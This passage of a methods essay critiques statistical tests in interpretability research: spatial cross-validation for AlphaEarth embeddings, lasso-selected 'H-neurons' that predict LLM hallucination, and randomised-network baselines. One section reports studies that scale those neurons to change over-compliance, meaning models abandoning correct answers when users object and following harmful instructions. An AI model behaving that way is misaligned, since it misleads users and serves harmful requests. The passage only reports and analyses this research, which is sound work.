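Ordinary cross-validation divides samples at random into a training set and a test set. In Rahman's data, most test samples would then have close neighbours in the training set. The transformer used five million of the 12.1 million samples, so with a random fivefold split, about nine in ten test samples would come from locations that also appear in the training set in another year. A model could score well by memorising locations.

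Block cross-validation instead holds out whole areas. Rahman divided the country into 2° by 2° blocks, about 220 km north to south and 170 km west to east, and put all the samples from each block in the same fold. The transformer's R² (the share of variance explained) fell by an average of only 0.017. The drop was 0.002 for elevation and greenness, but 0.083 for water runoff and 0.066 for rainfall in the wettest month. Rahman ran the check on only ten of the random forests, and their average drop was 0.009.

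These small drops show that the predictions don't depend on having samples from the same 200 km block, but not that they would work in an unfamiliar region. The blocks are small compared with the distances over which the coordinates vary. No point in a block is more than about 100 km from its edge, and neighbouring blocks are often in the training set. If a coordinate has a correlation length of 1,240 km and its correlation falls off exponentially, two points 100 km apart still correlate at 0.92.

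A stricter test would use larger blocks or a buffer, which is a strip around the test area from which the model gets no training samples. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) reports that buffered validation reduced the embeddings' lead over features from Sentinel satellite images. The right buffer width depends on the variables. In that study, spatial dependence faded out at about 7 km for the old-growth label and about 17 km for distance to a paved road.

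Block cross-validation measures how well all 64 coordinates together predict a variable in places left out of training, so it can't provide p-values for the table of correlations. A variable can be predictable from the whole embedding even if its correlation with A57 is a coincidence of geography. Block cross-validation also has no null hypothesis, so a drop of 0.017 is hard to interpret without knowing how well the same 64 smooth coordinates would predict an unrelated smooth map. They could predict it quite well when the blocks are small.

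Rahman also repeated the correlations separately for each year. For each coordinate, the 26 correlations in one year closely matched those in another, with an average correlation of 0.963. But the locations, elevation and soil were the same every year. Two maps that happened to line up in 2017 would still line up in 2023, so this check can't detect a coincidence of geography.

### Null maps that stay smooth

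A permutation test that shuffles values among individual locations creates maps with no spatial structure. Their correlations with the embedding are only about 0.001 for a million samples, so almost any real map correlates more strongly. A valid null map must be unrelated to the embedding but as smooth as the real one.

The simplest way to make one is to shift the real map. A researcher can move the rainfall map 600 km east, correlate it with the unmoved embedding, and repeat this for many distances and directions. Shifting all 26 variables together preserves the relationships among them. Recording the largest of the 1,664 correlations after each shift corrects for the number of tests, as in the max-statistic test for sentence embeddings.

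Shifting has practical limits. Part of the moved map ends up over the ocean, and wrapping it round puts the Pacific coast next to the Atlantic. Small shifts barely change the map, so the number of distinct shifts is limited. If there are only about 130, the smallest possible p-value is 1/131, or 0.008. That is small enough for a test based on the largest correlation, but far too large for a Bonferroni correction. Shifting also assumes that the map has the same kind of structure everywhere, which is not true when a shift moves the Rocky Mountains to Ohio.

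A second method creates artificial maps, or surrogates, with the same variogram as the real one. One way to do this is:

1. Calculate the variogram of the real map.
2. Shuffle the map's values among all locations.
3. Smooth the shuffled map by averaging each location with its neighbours.
4. Rescale the result and add some random noise to bring its variogram as close as possible to the real one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with different amounts of smoothing and keep the best match.
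6. Correlate this surrogate with the embedding, and start again from step 2 for the next one.

Surrogates avoid the problem of edges, and a researcher can make as many as needed. But a variogram records only the average similarity at each distance. A surrogate for temperature would be as smooth as the real map but not necessarily colder in the north, and it wouldn't follow coasts or mountain ranges. If the real maps share such features, surrogates can make an ordinary correlation look exceptional. Making a separate surrogate for each variable also breaks the relationships among the variables, which a joint test of all 26 would need to preserve.

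Benson and colleagues applied a null like this to sparse autoencoders they trained on AlphaEarth. They chose three features that were active on woody vegetation. For one feature, 80% of the 2,000 most active patches had a tropical rainforest climate. For another, 91% had a subarctic or continental climate. But random compact groups of forest patches of the same size matched the climate and biome maps about as well, because any compact part of the world's forests lies mostly in one or two climates. The matches alone therefore don't show that the features distinguish types of vegetation.

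Like ordinary shuffling, these nulls don't control for confounders. If A57 follows leaf area, and leaf area is high where rain is plentiful, A57's correlation with rainfall would still pass the test. Partial correlation could adjust for leaf area, but the result would also need a null that allows for spatial dependence.

### The dictionary in other places

A coordinate with a fixed meaning should keep that meaning in another country. In *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings*, El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues (2026) compared the 64 coordinates with 272 satellite measurements for surveyed fields in six farming areas of Morocco. Greenness correlated most strongly with A49 (0.72 to 0.73), whereas in the United States it correlated with A48. The other leading coordinates were A38 for an index of vegetation moisture (−0.72), A25 for a radar measure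 of vegetation structure (0.71) and A30 for short-wave infrared light (up to 0.67). None of A49, A38, A25 and A30 is among the 20 coordinates with the strongest correlations in Rahman's table.

Both results could be correct. Across the United States, greenness varies mainly between desert, farmland and forest, while the Moroccan sample contains mostly crops, orchards and bare soil. The coordinate that best separates the first set of land covers may not be the best for the second. Rahman's 26 variables also included soil moisture but not the vegetation moisture index or the radar and short-wave infrared measurements. El Moussaoui and colleagues describe their correlations as statistical associations, not as the meanings of coordinates. Differences among only six areas could also account for much of a correlation, however many fields each area contains.

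Ridge regression on all 64 coordinates explained about 90% of the variance in average greenness on held-out fields, compared with roughly half for A49 alone. Neither of the two kinds of probe predicted the date of peak greenness well, and the better one explained only 20 to 23% of its variance.

Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026), in *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, found that the embedding's structure also varies within the United States. At 10,000 locations, they compared the main direction of variation among the 100 nearest neighbours with the main direction for the whole country. The average cosine similarity, ignoring the sign, was 0.17. They give 0.125 as the value for random directions, though their formula gives 0.10. Either way, the directions that distinguish one part of the country from another are largely unrelated to those that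 distinguish places close together.

At a still finer scale, van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026), in *NeurEO*, studied 100 patches of British countryside, each 1.28 km across. They measured how far apart two pixels must be before their values on a coordinate become independent, and ignored any distance longer than the patch. These distances therefore describe local texture and don't conflict with the 1,240 km that Benson and colleagues found.

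They then tested whether coordinates with similar distances also correlate. The relationship was very weak (0.026) and not significant (p = 0.082). An ordinary permutation test avoids the problem of spatial dependence here because they shuffled the distances among the 64 coordinates and left the pixels in place.

Nine land-cover maps and an elevation map together explained an average of 46% of the variance in the embedding's coordinates. Ten directions from canonical correlation analysis explained 60%, but this figure is not comparable to the first, because the directions are mixtures of the coordinates themselves. Even ten directions unrelated to land cover would have explained part of the variance.

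Van der Plas and colleagues averaged the land cover around each pixel, weighted by the pixel's value on a coordinate, to find patterns that a pixel-by-pixel correlation would miss. Coordinate 47 was high on the northern edges of woods and low on the southern edges, perhaps because trees in Britain cast their shadows to the north. Such a coordinate could have almost no correlation with tree cover, because the two edges cancel out. They examined 640 combinations of coordinates and maps without a significance test for these patterns, so the finding needs to be confirmed on new patches.

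Single coordinates also tend to respond to several things. Benson and colleagues counted how many of 20 groups of land-surface classes, such as water or cropland, each raw coordinate could help identify. The median was 12. *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?* (2026) describes some coordinates as shared between several land-cover classes. A dictionary with one entry per coordinate omits most of these associations.

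### Comparing a place with itself

Much of the difficulty comes from comparing places that differ in many ways at once. *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface* (Young and Keshav, 2026) compares the same place before and after a known change. Climate, elevation and soil stay almost the same from one year to the next, so a fixed difference between places can't explain a feature that becomes active after a fire.

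One study used sparse autoencoder features from AlphaEarth and a similar embedding called Tessera. Part of the study looked at fields in the American Corn Belt where farmers grew corn in 2020 and soy the year after. The corn feature was active on 82% of these fields' pixels in the first year but only 5% in the second, while the soy feature's share went up from 5% to 83%. On fields that grew corn in both years, both shares stayed nearly constant. If the corn feature had been responding to the soil or climate of corn-growing areas, it would have stayed active after the switch.

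In a larger test, Young and Keshav assembled 3,940 cases on six continents, including fires, logging, landslides, new reservoirs and crop fields. For each type of disturbance and region, they chose a set of features using some of the events and tested it on the rest. The features' response peaked in the expected year or pair of years for 85% of the held-out disturbances.

Some features would peak at the right time by chance, so the study compared each chosen set with random sets of the same size, scored on the same events. The chosen features had a success rate of 62% for Australian fires and 100% for landslides after heavy rain, compared with 37% for random features in both cases. They did significantly better than random features in all 14 settings where the test was about dates. Because the random features came from the same embeddings and places, they were subject to the same spatial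 dependence.

Events in one region and year can share weather or satellite problems, so the cases are not fully independent. The approach also works only for attributes that change, so it can't show whether a coordinate follows elevation or soil type.

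## Hallucination neurons and redundant coordinates

Even a fairly small language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and many of them carry overlapping information. If a search finds a few dozen that predict some behaviour, others might have predicted it equally well. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported from one such search that fewer than one neuron in a thousand is enough to predict hallucination, in which a model gives a fluent, plausible answer that is false.

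### A sparse classifier for false answers

Gao and colleagues asked each model questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time. For each neuron in the MLP layers, they then measured

contribution = length of the vector the neuron adds to its layer's output / length of the layer's whole output.

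They averaged this over the tokens that stated the answer and, separately, over the other tokens. A logistic regression learned to tell the answer tokens of false answers from everything else. Training minimised

prediction error + λ Σ |θⱼ|,

where θⱼ is the weight of neuron j. The second term is the lasso's penalty, also called an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-neurons".

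The table compares classifiers built on these neurons with classifiers built on equally many random ones. Guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Share of neurons | Trivia, selected / random | Biomedical, selected / random | Invented topics, selected / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 78.4 / 61.7 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001% | 81.0 / 61.1 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
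| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9 / 62.0 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6 / 65.2 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1 / 56.1 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7 / 68.4 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The selected neurons outperform random neurons in every test except the one on invented topics in Llama-3.1-8B. The classifiers were trained only on trivia, so their accuracy on biomedical questions is good evidence that the result isn't just a quirk of one dataset. But in Gemma-3-4B, the selected set contains only about 35 of 348,160 neurons, and outperforming 35 random neurons doesn't show that no other set of 35 would do as well.

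The small share also depends partly on λ. Gao and colleagues chose λ to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's trivia performance with the selected neurons switched off. The trivia term favours sets small enough to remove without hurting that performance.

### Turning the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and tested the models for four forms of what they call over-compliance: accepting a false premise, believing misleading context, abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, and following harmful instructions. Compliance generally rose with the factor in all four tests, although some curves dipped in places. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points for each unit increase in the factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones.

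This is the strongest part of their case because the search used only trivia answers, which did not guarantee an effect on, say, responses to harmful instructions. The effect suggests that these neurons influence how readily a model goes along with a request.

It is weaker evidence about hallucination itself, because none of the four tests measures ordinary factual accuracy. The paper's main text also reports no run that scales random neurons, so it is unclear how much of the effect scaling other neurons would produce. Gao and colleagues say that suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination effectively.

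### Why an L1 penalty picks between near-copies almost arbitrarily

Suppose two neurons are exact copies, and a classifier needs a total weight of 2 across them. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) give identical predictions and the same L1 penalty of 2λ, so nothing favours one over another. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, is 4λ for the first two and 2λ for the third, so it splits the weight evenly.

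When two neurons are near-copies, small sampling differences determine which one an L1 penalty selects. Suppose the two neurons correlate at 0.95 with each other and each has a true correlation of 0.50 with hallucination. For simplicity, we fit a lasso, which minimises half the mean squared error plus the L1 penalty, with all variables standardised and λ = 0.4.

| Sample | r, neuron 1 | r, neuron 2 | Weight, neuron 1 | Weight, neuron 2 |
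|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.105 | 0 |
| B | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0 | 0.105 |

In sample A, neuron 1 gets a weight of 0.505 − 0.4 = 0.105. That leaves 0.495 − 0.95 × 0.105 = 0.395 for neuron 2 to explain. This is below the penalty of 0.4, so neuron 2's weight stays at exactly zero. In sample B, the two neurons swap roles.

A gap of about 0.005 between the measured correlations is enough to exclude one neuron. With 2,000 responses and roughly normal data, chance alone produces a gap that large about 40% of the time. Two researchers with different samples could therefore identify different neurons as the hallucination neuron. Their classifiers would be equally accurate, and swapping one neuron for the other would barely change the accuracy of either.

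### The search repeated on Gemma

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with real H-neurons. They repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B, one of the six models in the original study, and on MedGemma 4B, a related medical model. They used 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ-Open (web questions). Their penalty left between 2 and 9 neurons, compared with about 35 for Gemma in the original study.

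They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The last three rows show their checks on Gemma. The TriviaQA figures in those rows come from a separate run that selected 10 neurons.

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, Gemma | 0.811 | 0.974 | 0.628 |
| AUROC, MedGemma | 0.735 | 0.955 | 0.612 |
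| Selected neurons that correlate above 0.7 with an unselected one | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average overlap between resampled selections | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that also rank at the top under an L2 penalty | 1 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

Detection replicates clearly on two of the three datasets and weakly on the third. Cavus and colleagues also claim larger gaps over the baseline than the original study, but the comparison isn't valid because their gap is AUROC minus 0.5, while the original figures they cite are differences in accuracy between selected and random neurons. They also counted refusals as incorrect, so a question the model always declined to answer would count as hallucinated. Their classifiers may therefore work partly by detecting refusals.

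The correlation check shows collinearity, meaning that some predictors nearly duplicate others. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 correlate above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set. Chance can't easily explain this, because with 500 responses, a neuron's strongest correlation with 348,000 unrelated neurons would be only about 0.21. However, two neurons that correlate at 0.7 share only about half their variance, so the partner isn't necessarily an equal substitute. Removing the selected neurons and searching again would test whether it is.

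The disagreement between the penalties fits the same explanation. If many neurons carry the same information, an L2 penalty gives each a small weight, so none ranks high, while an L1 penalty gives a large weight to one or two.

### How often a neuron gets selected

One way to check an unstable search is to repeat it on resampled data and count how often it selects each neuron. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) developed this into a general method. The researcher draws many random subsamples, runs the search on each, and keeps only the variables selected in more than a set fraction of the runs. Under certain conditions, this limits the number of false discoveries.

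Cavus and colleagues used five bootstrap resamples and compared the selected sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined. A value of 0.47 for sets of ten means that about six neurons appear in both. Two random sets of ten would almost never share even one, so the search seems to select from a limited group of candidates rather than arbitrarily from the whole network. The figure may overstate how well selections would agree on fresh data, because two bootstrap resamples share about 40% of the original questions.

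An informative neuron can have a low selection frequency. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) describes how highly correlated variables divide selections between them. In the two-neuron example, each neuron might be selected half the time and miss a threshold of 0.6, although one or the other is selected every time. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) cites Faletto and Bien's proof of this effect in a simple linear model with two highly correlated, equally relevant variables and a third, less relevant one. As the sample grows, the selection frequencies of the first two approach 0.5 and that of the third approaches 1, so ranking by frequency alone would put the least relevant variable first.

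The remedy is to cluster the correlated neurons and record how often the search selects any member of each cluster, instead of counting single neurons. This requires the right clusters, as *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) points out. That paper instead compares the subspaces that the selected variables span, so replacing a variable with a close substitute hardly affects the result. *A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) weights the lasso penalty by a ranking of the variables' predictive power that accounts for their correlations. This makes the list of selected variables more repeatable, but it still leaves out one variable when the method chooses between two near-copies.

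### Different neurons, similar predictions

Cavus and colleagues also compared the neurons selected on different datasets. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ sets share four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open share one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open share none. Three neurons appear in both Gemma's TriviaQA set and MedGemma's BioASQ set. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 appears in both of these sets and in Gemma's BioASQ set.

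They report a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the four shared neurons, under the null hypothesis that the search picks at random from all 348,160 neurons. This null is too easy to reject, because some neurons vary more than others or respond to answers of any kind, and a search might favour them whatever the label. Rerunning the search with other labels, such as the length of the answer, would show how often the same neurons recur for reasons unrelated to hallucination.

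The classifiers transferred better than the overlap would suggest. The one trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although the two datasets share no selected neurons. On NQ-Open, the TriviaQA classifier scored 0.721 and NQ-Open's own classifier 0.702, so at least on that dataset, a nearly disjoint set of neurons predicted hallucination just as well.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested alternative sets more directly in *Readable but Not Controllable*, using four models answering medical questions. Within each model's best layer, they compared the neurons that individually predicted hallucination best with random sets of the same size. The selected neurons predicted clearly better only in sets of fewer than about 50, and their advantage had disappeared by about 300. This doesn't contradict the original comparison with random neurons, because most sets in that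 comparison were small. The same kind of L1 classifier kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons in the 2026 study, so the number it keeps is not a fixed property of hallucination.

The next table gives their AUROC scores. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the score of a classifier whose only input is which of the four datasets a question came from.

| Model | Best selected set | 500 random neurons | Dataset alone |
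|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.67 |

The dataset is a confounder. BioMistral hallucinated on 61% of questions in one dataset and under 5% in another, so the style of question alone predicts hallucination fairly well. For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the random neurons may have matched the selected ones only because almost any neurons are enough to distinguish the datasets. The evidence for redundancy is much stronger for Llama, whose scores are far higher than knowing the dataset alone would give.

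### Hallucination in other subjects

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, searched for hallucination neurons in five models on six kinds of task: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and faulty code. Classifiers trained on one kind of task averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on that kind and 0.563 on the others. Even on the same task, changing only the random seed gave sets of neurons with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467.

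The poor transfer may not contradict the results on TriviaQA and BioASQ, because those datasets all consist of short factual questions. In the study by Vaddi and Vaddi, a "hallucination" could also be a wrong judgement about the sentiment of a financial sentence or the safety of a piece of code. Different neurons may predict these different kinds of error. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.7, which they attribute to shared logical reasoning. Both tests are multiple-choice, so the shared format could also explain it.

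### From a readable attribute to one the model uses

None of these detection scores shows that a model uses what the classifier reads. Ravichander and colleagues, whose networks encoded tense without needing it, also ran a simpler test in 2020. A network judged whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer units encoded c less, so spare capacity may partly explain why it was encoded.

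The results of changing a model's activations are easy to misread when information is redundant. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example with two coordinates that both equal an attribute y, so h = (y, y). A probe reads the first coordinate, and the researcher sets that coordinate to zero.

| What the model reads | Its output after the deletion | A new probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | Collapses | Unchanged |
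| Second coordinate | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The attribute is still present in both rows. If deleting a coordinate has a large effect, the model depends on that coordinate, but the information may also be stored elsewhere. If deleting it has no effect, the model may still use the attribute. If the model instead added the two coordinates together, deleting either would change the output, even though the other would still carry the attribute.

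Jiang found the same pattern in small networks trained to track bracket depth and parity (whether a count is odd or even). For bracket depth in a transformer, deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, yet a newly fitted probe still predicted the depth perfectly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar result for the language of a text. Removing an estimated language subspace reduced the original probe's accuracy to near chance in some cases, while retrained probes stayed near maximum accuracy.

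Amnesic probing, introduced by Elazar and colleagues in 2021, is a stronger test. It removes one direction after another until no new linear probe can find the attribute, then measures how the model's behaviour changes. When Jiang did this in two pretrained models, the models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% after random subspaces of the same size were removed. The models did depend on information that deleting one direction had not removed. The removal can also delete other information, but *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that these two newer methods remove the target more completely and distort the rest less.

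A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to where an intervention will work. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B, but intervening had its largest and by far its clearest effect at layer 5.

### Interventions on hallucination neurons

Cavus and colleagues switched off their selected neurons and, for comparison, random neurons from the same layers. The table shows the share of correct answers.

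| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

They conclude that the selected neurons have a significant effect beyond that of random ones. But their significance test compares switching the selected neurons off with leaving them alone, not with changing random neurons. In Gemma, the random neurons account for 1.4 of the 2.4 points. In MedGemma, changing random neurons shifted accuracy more than changing the selected ones did, and in the opposite direction.

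Switching off the selected neurons also made both models slightly less accurate. If the neurons caused false answers, accuracy should have risen. Switching off a neuron can change the output without changing the attribute in the neuron's label. Tiwari and colleagues' experiment on true and false statements also shows this kind of effect. When they deleted 16 features shared by the probe and the model's decision, 86 of 800 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 changed the other way. The deletion made the model more likely to answer "false", and its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

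Two other attempts to control hallucination found no significant effect. Vaddi and Vaddi switched off H-neurons in three models, which changed the hallucination rate by 0.2 percentage points (p = 0.32). Vankadaru and colleagues compared targeted steering with controls in 16 combinations of model and dataset, and found no significant difference in any of them after Holm's correction. Some of those tests had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, too few to detect a modest effect.

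These null results don't refute Gao and colleagues' intervention experiments, which measured over-compliance instead of factual accuracy, because the same neurons could affect one without affecting the other. Random neurons are a weak comparison for showing that these particular neurons are special, since most have little to do with hallucination. Cavus and colleagues suggest a stricter test, intervening on neurons that correlate highly with the selected ones, but have not yet run it. If intervening on these correlated neurons changed the model's behaviour just as much, the effect would belong to the whole group.

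## Randomly initialised networks as a comparison

Comparing selected neurons with random ones from the same trained model can't show what training contributed, because training shaped both. A researcher can test for training's contribution by repeating the whole analysis on a randomised network, which has the same architecture but random weights. If the randomised network gives an equally good result, the trained network's result is not evidence that training put the attribute there.

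### A dead salmon and an untrained BERT

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with methods that were standard at the time. The analysis found regions of the fish's brain that seemed to predict social emotions. This kind of analysis tests thousands of small volumes of brain separately. If each of 10,000 volumes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing by accident, about ten will pass even in a dead brain.

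In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after this study, Méloux and colleagues report a similar result with a language model. They gave BERT random weights, computed its embeddings of 300 sentences from film reviews, and extracted the principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. Several components correlated with the reviews' positive or negative labels at p < 0.05, and a linear probe predicted the labels better than chance.

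One possible explanation is the number of tests, as with the salmon. Among 50 unrelated components, an average of 2.5 would pass by chance.

The other is that the embeddings contain information about the words. A randomised BERT still gives each word its own fixed vector. If these vectors have length 1 and 768 random coordinates, any two are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√768 = 0.036 in size. We can subtract the vector for "terrible" from the vector for "excellent" and take the dot product of the result with the sum of the word vectors in a 20-word sentence. The word "excellent" adds about 1 to the total and "terrible" subtracts about 1, while the other 19 words together typically add or subtract only about 0.22. Sentences with "excellent" and sentences with "terrible" therefore end up about nine standard deviations apart. Each layer of BERT adds its output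 to its input, so random layers blur this information without erasing it. The random weights contain no information about sentiment, but a probe can learn from the labels which words are positive.

The correlations alone can't show which explanation is right. Chance would produce a few weak correlations over several dozen components, but so would real word information spread thinly over many of them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations should not remain significant after a correction for the number of tests, so chance is enough to explain them. If the probe was accurate on sentences it was not trained on, it is more informative than the correlations because it is a single test. With 300 sentences, an accuracy above about 56% would be hard to attribute to chance.

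Shuffling the labels would test the first explanation, because if the correlations come from the number of tests, shuffled labels will produce equally strong ones just as often. It wouldn't detect the second, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the words. A probe that has learned to recognise "excellent" will do much better on the real labels than on shuffled ones, even if the network is untrained. The permutation test would correctly reject the hypothesis that the embeddings are unrelated to sentiment, but a careless reader could mistake this for evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment.

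| Source of the result | Shuffled labels | Randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, over many tests | Not significant | Not significant |
| Word information that random weights preserve | Significant | Not significant |
| Information that training made easier to read | Significant | Significant |

### Ranking the trained network among random ones

The test that Méloux and colleagues propose works as follows:

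1. Run the analysis on the trained network and record one number, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Draw new random weights for the same architecture.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on the randomised network, including any selection of components and the fitting of the probe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and count how many randomised networks do at least as well as the trained one.

The p-value is (1 + this count)/(B + 1), as in a permutation test. The labels and sentences stay the same throughout, so anything a probe can learn from the words alone doesn't count in the trained network's favour.

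Comparing a trained network with randomly initialised ones rules out only results that random networks typically reproduce, although the first version of the paper claims that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain once all the weights are randomised. A trained network with no real advantage will still pass the test 5% of the time, and a confounded result can pass much more often. For example, suppose training makes the subject of a review easier to read from the embedding, and horror films get worse reviews. The trained network would then predict sentiment better than random ones without representing sentiment.

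The p-value also accounts only for variation in the random weights. Every network processes the same sentences, so a small advantage on 1,000 sentences might disappear on another 1,000. Méloux and colleagues recommend measuring this kind of uncertainty separately, for example by resampling the data.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

They tried the test on three attributes. The results in the table come from the first version (December 2025), which compared each trained network with 20 randomised ones. They used only linear probes and measured their performance on held-out items with tenfold cross-validation.

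| Attribute | Network and data | What was random | Layers that beat the randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT, 1,000 sentences | The whole model | None |
| Part of speech | BERT, 500 sentences | The whole model | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude | Pythia-160M, names of places | Transformer blocks only | Final layers |

For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the randomised networks. A layer that beat all 20 randomised networks would have had p = 1/21 = 0.048. If the threshold was the usual 0.05, then at every layer at least one randomised network must have done as well as the trained one or better. This supports the second explanation of the original demonstration, that sentiment can be read from the words even after they pass through random weights.

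BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the randomised networks grew in the later layers, although it never became significant. The probe may also have hidden some of the difference, because it fitted 768 weights to 900 training sentences and so probably overfitted on trained and untrained embeddings alike. More training sentences or a stronger penalty on the weights might make the difference clearer.

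For parts of speech, the comparison changed the conclusion less. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as in earlier work, and these layers also beat the randomised networks. But their advantage over those networks was much smaller than their advantage over a baseline that gives every word the most common label.

The place experiment averaged the activations over the tokens of each name and used ridge regression to predict the place's coordinates. The first version reports an R² of about 0.12 for the token embeddings and says it decreases to 0.38 after randomised transformer blocks, which is impossible. The revised version of November 2026 reports about 0.45 for the embeddings, which is consistent with a decrease to 0.38.

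Most of the readable information about location was therefore already in the token embeddings. The pieces of a name are probably enough for a rough guess, because "-ville" and "San" are more common in some parts of the world than in others. In the final layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the average randomised one, so the trained blocks did something that random blocks did not. But this test compares the trained network with the randomised average of 0.38, not with the embeddings' score of 0.45. A trained layer with an R² of 0.43 could pass easily, even though location would be harder to read from it than from the embeddings. To claim that the blocks add information about location, a researcher would also have to compare them with the embeddings directly.

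### Twenty networks and twelve layers

Méloux and colleagues argue that the number of randomised networks needn't be large, because the test is valid for any number and 20 already allow a p-value below 0.05. This is correct for a single test, but a researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT or Pythia-160M needs to correct for multiple comparisons.

| Randomised networks | Smallest possible p | Bonferroni threshold, 12 layers | Layers that must reach the smallest p to pass Benjamini-Hochberg |
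|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.0042 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0042 | 3 |
| 239 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 1 |

With 20 randomised networks, no layer can be significant after Bonferroni correction, and after Benjamini-Hochberg correction either all 12 layers are significant or none are. The part-of-speech result, which is significant only in the middle layers, would fail both corrections. The revised version uses 100 networks, which is still too few for Bonferroni.

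Several neighbouring layers passed together, but this is weak evidence because they share most of their information, so a chance result in one tends to appear in the next. The agreement with earlier work on parts of speech is better evidence.

The max-statistic method needs fewer random networks. At each layer, the researcher converts every network's score to a number of standard deviations from the layer's average, which includes the trained network, and then records each network's highest value over the 12 layers. Ranking the trained network's highest value among the others gives one p-value for all the layers together, which can fall below 0.05 with 20 random networks. The conversion is necessary because random networks may do better at some layers than at others.

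The size of the difference can also be more informative than the p-value. Pythia's final layers beat the randomised networks by 25 standard deviations, but with 20 randomised networks the p-value is 0.048, the same as if those layers had barely beaten the best one.

### Random labels for each word

A control task keeps the network and changes the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 parts of speech and used that label wherever the word appeared. If "dog" gets the label "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test sentences is labelled an adverb. Ordinary shuffling would give each occurrence its own label, and no probe could predict those labels on new sentences. A probe can learn the control task, but only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

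They used ELMo, a 2018 language model whose embedding of a word depends on the rest of the sentence. On its first layer, a linear probe predicted the real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the second probe did almost as well on random labels, its accuracy on the real task is poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced its accuracy on the random labels to 80.6% and hardly affected its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, didn't help.

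Hewitt and Liang also included an untrained network, and their results show how a comparison with random weights can mislead. This network used ELMo's trained word embeddings, but the layers above them, which read the sentence, were randomly initialised. The table shows the linear probe's accuracy. Selectivity is the difference between the first two columns.

| Embedding | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
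|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
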